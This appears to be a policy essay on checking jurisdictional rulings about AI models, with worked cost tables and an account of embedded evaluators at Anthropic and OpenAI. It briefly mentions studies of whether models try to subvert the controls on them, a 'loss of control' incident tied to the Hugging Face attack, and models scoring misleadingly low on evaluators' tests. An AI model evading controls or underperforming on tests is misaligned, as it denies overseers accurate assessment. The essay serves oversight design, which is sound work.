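A body with an interest in the answer tends to err in the same direction each time, so its mistakes add up. But an interest does not always make an outside check necessary. Nobody needs to check the claim of a developer that used 10^23 operations and wants to stay below a threshold of 10^26, because it is so far below the limit. A neutral body can also get the answer wrong, as the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's ruling on hacking warrants showed.

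High stakes matter most when nobody can reverse a mistake. If the hypothetical regulator wrongly leaves the distilled model out of its jurisdiction and the developer publishes the weights, the regulator cannot recall the copies by changing its ruling later. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the distilled model is good at repairing software flaws, and criminals are already using one of those flaws to attack hospitals. A month of review could then do more harm than the mistake it was supposed to prevent.

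A lack of objections to a regulator's decision that a model is outside its jurisdiction is a reason for an outside check. Courts normally wait for a complaint, and the people endangered by a wrongly excluded model may not know it exists. But correct exclusions also go unchallenged, so if a regulator excludes 10,000 small models and nobody objects, it is probably right about nearly all of them. A reviewer should therefore check a sample rather than reopen every file.

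These are all reasons to want an outside check, but a poor reviewer would only replace one doubtful answer with another. How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the question. The judge in the MetLife case, for example, needed no expertise in insurance. When no suitable reviewer exists, as in Duško Tadić's case, it is better for a body to judge its own authority than for no one to consider the question.

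### An example with 100 models

Suppose a regulator rules on whether 100 borderline models fall within its jurisdiction, and wrongly includes 10 and wrongly excludes 10. Companies appeal only against inclusions, and a reviewer corrects 8 of the wrong ones, leaving 12 errors. If outsiders can also ask for a review and the reviewer corrects 5 of the wrong exclusions, 7 errors remain.

By this count, the companies' appeals look more useful than the outsiders' requests, but the two kinds of error may not do equal harm. Suppose a wrongful inclusion does 1 unit of harm, mostly through unnecessary testing and paperwork, and a wrongful exclusion does 20, because an unsupervised model might do serious damage. The table compares the total harm under these weights with the total if the weights were reversed.

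| Who can ask for review | Wrongful inclusions left | Wrongful exclusions left | Cost if exclusions cost 20 | Cost if inclusions cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 210 | 210 |
| Companies | 2 | 10 | 202 | 50 |
| Companies and outsiders | 2 | 5 | 102 | 45 |

When wrongful exclusions are the more serious mistake, company appeals account for 8 of the 13 corrections but save only 8 units, while outsiders' requests save 100. When wrongful inclusions are more serious, company appeals save 160 units and outsiders' requests save only 5. A legislature therefore has to decide which mistake it fears more before it chooses who can ask for a review.

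Delay and fees can cancel the benefit of an outside check. Suppose outsiders have to refer 25 exclusions to get 5 corrected. If each referral adds 1 unit in delay and fees, the total with costly exclusions rises from 102 to 127, still far below 202. The benefit disappears only at 4 units per referral, but with costly inclusions it disappears at 0.2.

The rules that apply during a review matter even more. Suppose companies also appeal against 20 correct inclusions, and each appeal lasts a quarter of the time the model is in use. If the company's duties stop during the appeal, each of those 20 models goes unsupervised for a quarter of its life, which adds 5 units per model. The appeals then add 100 units and save 8, so the total with costly exclusions is about 302, and the regulator would do better to allow no appeals. If the duties continue, the 8 companies that win carry them unnecessarily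 during the appeal, which adds only 2 units.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the weight of 20. The example also assumes that outsiders know which models the regulator left out. If they don't, they cannot refer any, and the total stays at 202.

### Choosing the tools

A legislature or company can choose from at least six tools, and most of them correct only one kind of error.

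| Tool | Error it mainly corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for declining a case | Wrongful exclusion | The body writes nothing about models it never examined |
| A record of exclusions | Repeated wrongful exclusions | Someone has to study it |
| A right for outsiders to refer cases | Wrongful exclusion | Outsiders must know about the model, and rivals may abuse the right |
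| Automatic referral of close calls | Both | Someone must define "close" |
| Deadlines | A delay that works like a ruling for one side | Rushed decisions |
| Duties that apply during review | Harm from a wrongful exclusion, and stalling by companies | They make a wrongful inclusion more expensive |

Written reasons and a record of exclusions are easy to produce, but they correct mistakes only when someone acts on them. They work best when outsiders also have a right to refer cases, because an outsider who can read why the regulator left out a model can dispute those specific reasons. The EU's scientific panel can raise such a case, but the Commission need not act on its alert. A stronger right would require an answer by a fixed date.

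Of these tools, only automatic referral can bring an individual case to a reviewer when no one has noticed a mistake. The body should not decide which calls are close, since it could avoid review by declaring every case obvious. A statute could instead require referral of any model whose training computation was within a factor of three of the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, that range is about 3.3×10^25 to 3×10^26, so the distilled model, at 4×10^25, would qualify.

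A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the body misses it. If the regulator's silence counted as an exclusion, an understaffed regulator would exclude models by neglect. Where wrongly excluding a model is worse than wrongly including one, it makes sense to treat the model as included until the regulator answers, but only for light duties such as testing and reporting incidents.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

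Courts can decide what a statute or charter means, but few people outside the AI companies can judge what a new model can do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within it. Sam Altman followed that month by promising that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

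Anthropic announced its most far-reaching arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

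METR has published unwelcome findings before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Before the agreement with METR, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for that work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter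 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists financial and operational independence from the company among Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on one client, but it would still have an interest in protecting the partnership.

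METR has more money of its own. According to its *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that AI companies also give METR computing credits. METR might worry more about losing access to the companies' models than about losing those credits, because without access it could do little evaluation.

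Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not pick its examiners. The White House Accord does not settle who should choose the evaluators. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications or independence and does not require anyone to publish the results. Illinois will require audits from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but these have a similar weakness because the company being audited hires the auditor.

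### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

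Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour, on terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI does not pay Transluce but covers the cost of computation. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions, and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

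Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

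The more serious gap is in what OpenAI has asked the assessors to examine. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor that found a powerful model outside the safety framework would therefore have no clear mandate to say whether the framework should cover it. The assessors' own remit is also a problem, because the company they assess has the most say in setting it. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better in this respect, because METR can publish its view of the company's practices. But nobody has to act on that view. Discussing a government plan to review models, Hatheway argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

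Evaluators are also scarce. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. If one person needed three weeks for each of the 100 borderline models, a team of six would need 50 weeks to cover them all.

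More staff do not guarantee reliable answers either. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together. Limited access makes the results even less reliable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often receive too little information and time. They also note that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

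Outside reviewers exist, but they are few, and the companies choose them. They could already help settle a dispute about a particular model's capabilities, but they could not yet check every doubtful ruling, and their agreements with OpenAI do not give them that task.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, because an employee can point out a model or problem that they didn't know to ask about. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

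They responded with an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, warning that the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, although talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

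OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They gave no details. They also said that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

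Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees cautious if they do not know what the three did wrong. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that, according to Balesni, former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator would protect them and make real breaches easier to prove.

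### Who checks the checker

An outside reviewer can also be biased or wrong, and so can anyone who reviews the reviewer. As Waldron pointed out, some institution has to rule last. One way to decide where to stop is to compare the cost of another round of review with the cost of the errors it would prevent. In the example with 100 models, 5 wrongful exclusions remained after outsiders could ask for review, and those errors cost 100 units. If each further round caught half of the remaining errors, the first three rounds would save 50, 25 and 12.5 units. If each round cost 20 units, only the first two would be worthwhile.

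That calculation overstates the value of extra rounds if the reviewers resemble one another. If a model scores misleadingly low on one evaluator's tests, a second evaluator who runs the same tests will get the same misleading result. If the second round caught only one error in ten, it would save 10 units and cost 20. A reviewer with different methods, information and funders is therefore more useful than another similar one.

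Reviewers can also check one another without a final superior. For example, under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, Transluce can take disputes about access to the Safety and Security Committee, and the committee receives findings that the company's managers might have preferred to keep from it. This mutual check is weak because both reviewers depend on OpenAI for information. It would be stronger if either could take a dispute to someone the company had not chosen.

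A public authority can provide an outside check, though usually late. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, and that the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an evaluator could only request. But a lawsuit may take years, and California filed this one four months after the attack.

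Public authorities could also test the reviewers directly. For example, a regulator could add ten models whose capabilities it already knew to an evaluator's caseload without identifying them. If the evaluator misjudged four of them, the regulator would learn that the evaluator needed better methods or closer supervision, without having to repeat all its work.

### A procedure for the two invented cases

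For the distilled model, the legislature should require developers to report any training run above 10^25 operations. The regulator would then learn of the model without relying on the developer's view of its capability, and at 4×10^25 operations the model would go to review automatically. The regulator would have 30 days to rule on whether the model had "equivalent capability", and would publish its reasons either way.

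Three technical experts would then check the test results within another 30 days. A separate public body could draw the three by lot from its own list of qualified people, so that neither the regulator nor the developer chooses them, and leave out anyone with recent ties to the developer or its rivals. The developer could see the regulator's results and submit its own, and outsiders could send evidence. The experts could also run tests that the developer had not seen. MINT Research describes a similar project, in which Google cannot see an evaluator's prompts.

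During those 60 days the developer would have to test the model and report incidents. It could offer the model on its own servers, where access could be withdrawn later, but would need a judge's permission to publish the weights. If the regulator missed its deadline, the light duties of testing and reporting would continue, but the ban on publishing weights would end after 90 days unless a judge extended it.

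A court would decide what "equivalent capability" means if the developer or another public agency asked. The agency's right to ask matters because a private group might be unable to show the injury that American courts require. A ruling that the model was outside the law would lapse after a year, or sooner if new tests contradicted it.

The internal model needs a different procedure, because outsiders don't know it exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The company should therefore use its computing records to compile a list of every large model in training or internal use, and regularly give that list to its safety board and an embedded evaluator.

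Within two weeks, the board would decide whether the engineers' use of the model was a "major release". Its answer would bind the company unless an outside arbitrator overturned it within the next 30 days. The charter could name an independent institution to appoint the arbitrator, so that the company could not pick a sympathetic one. The engineers could keep using the model under monitoring in the meantime, but the company could not give it to more staff or use it to build a successor.

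The company would have no reason to appeal if the board declined the case, so the evaluator should have the same right to go to the arbitrator. The evaluator would also need permission to tell the arbitrator and the attorney general what it had found about internal models, even if it could not tell the public. Employees would need a written promise that they could answer the evaluator's questions without asking a manager first.

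The company could still escape all of this by rewriting the charter, so any amendment that narrows the board's remit should require the consent of someone outside the company. The charter of Meta's Oversight Board already has this protection.
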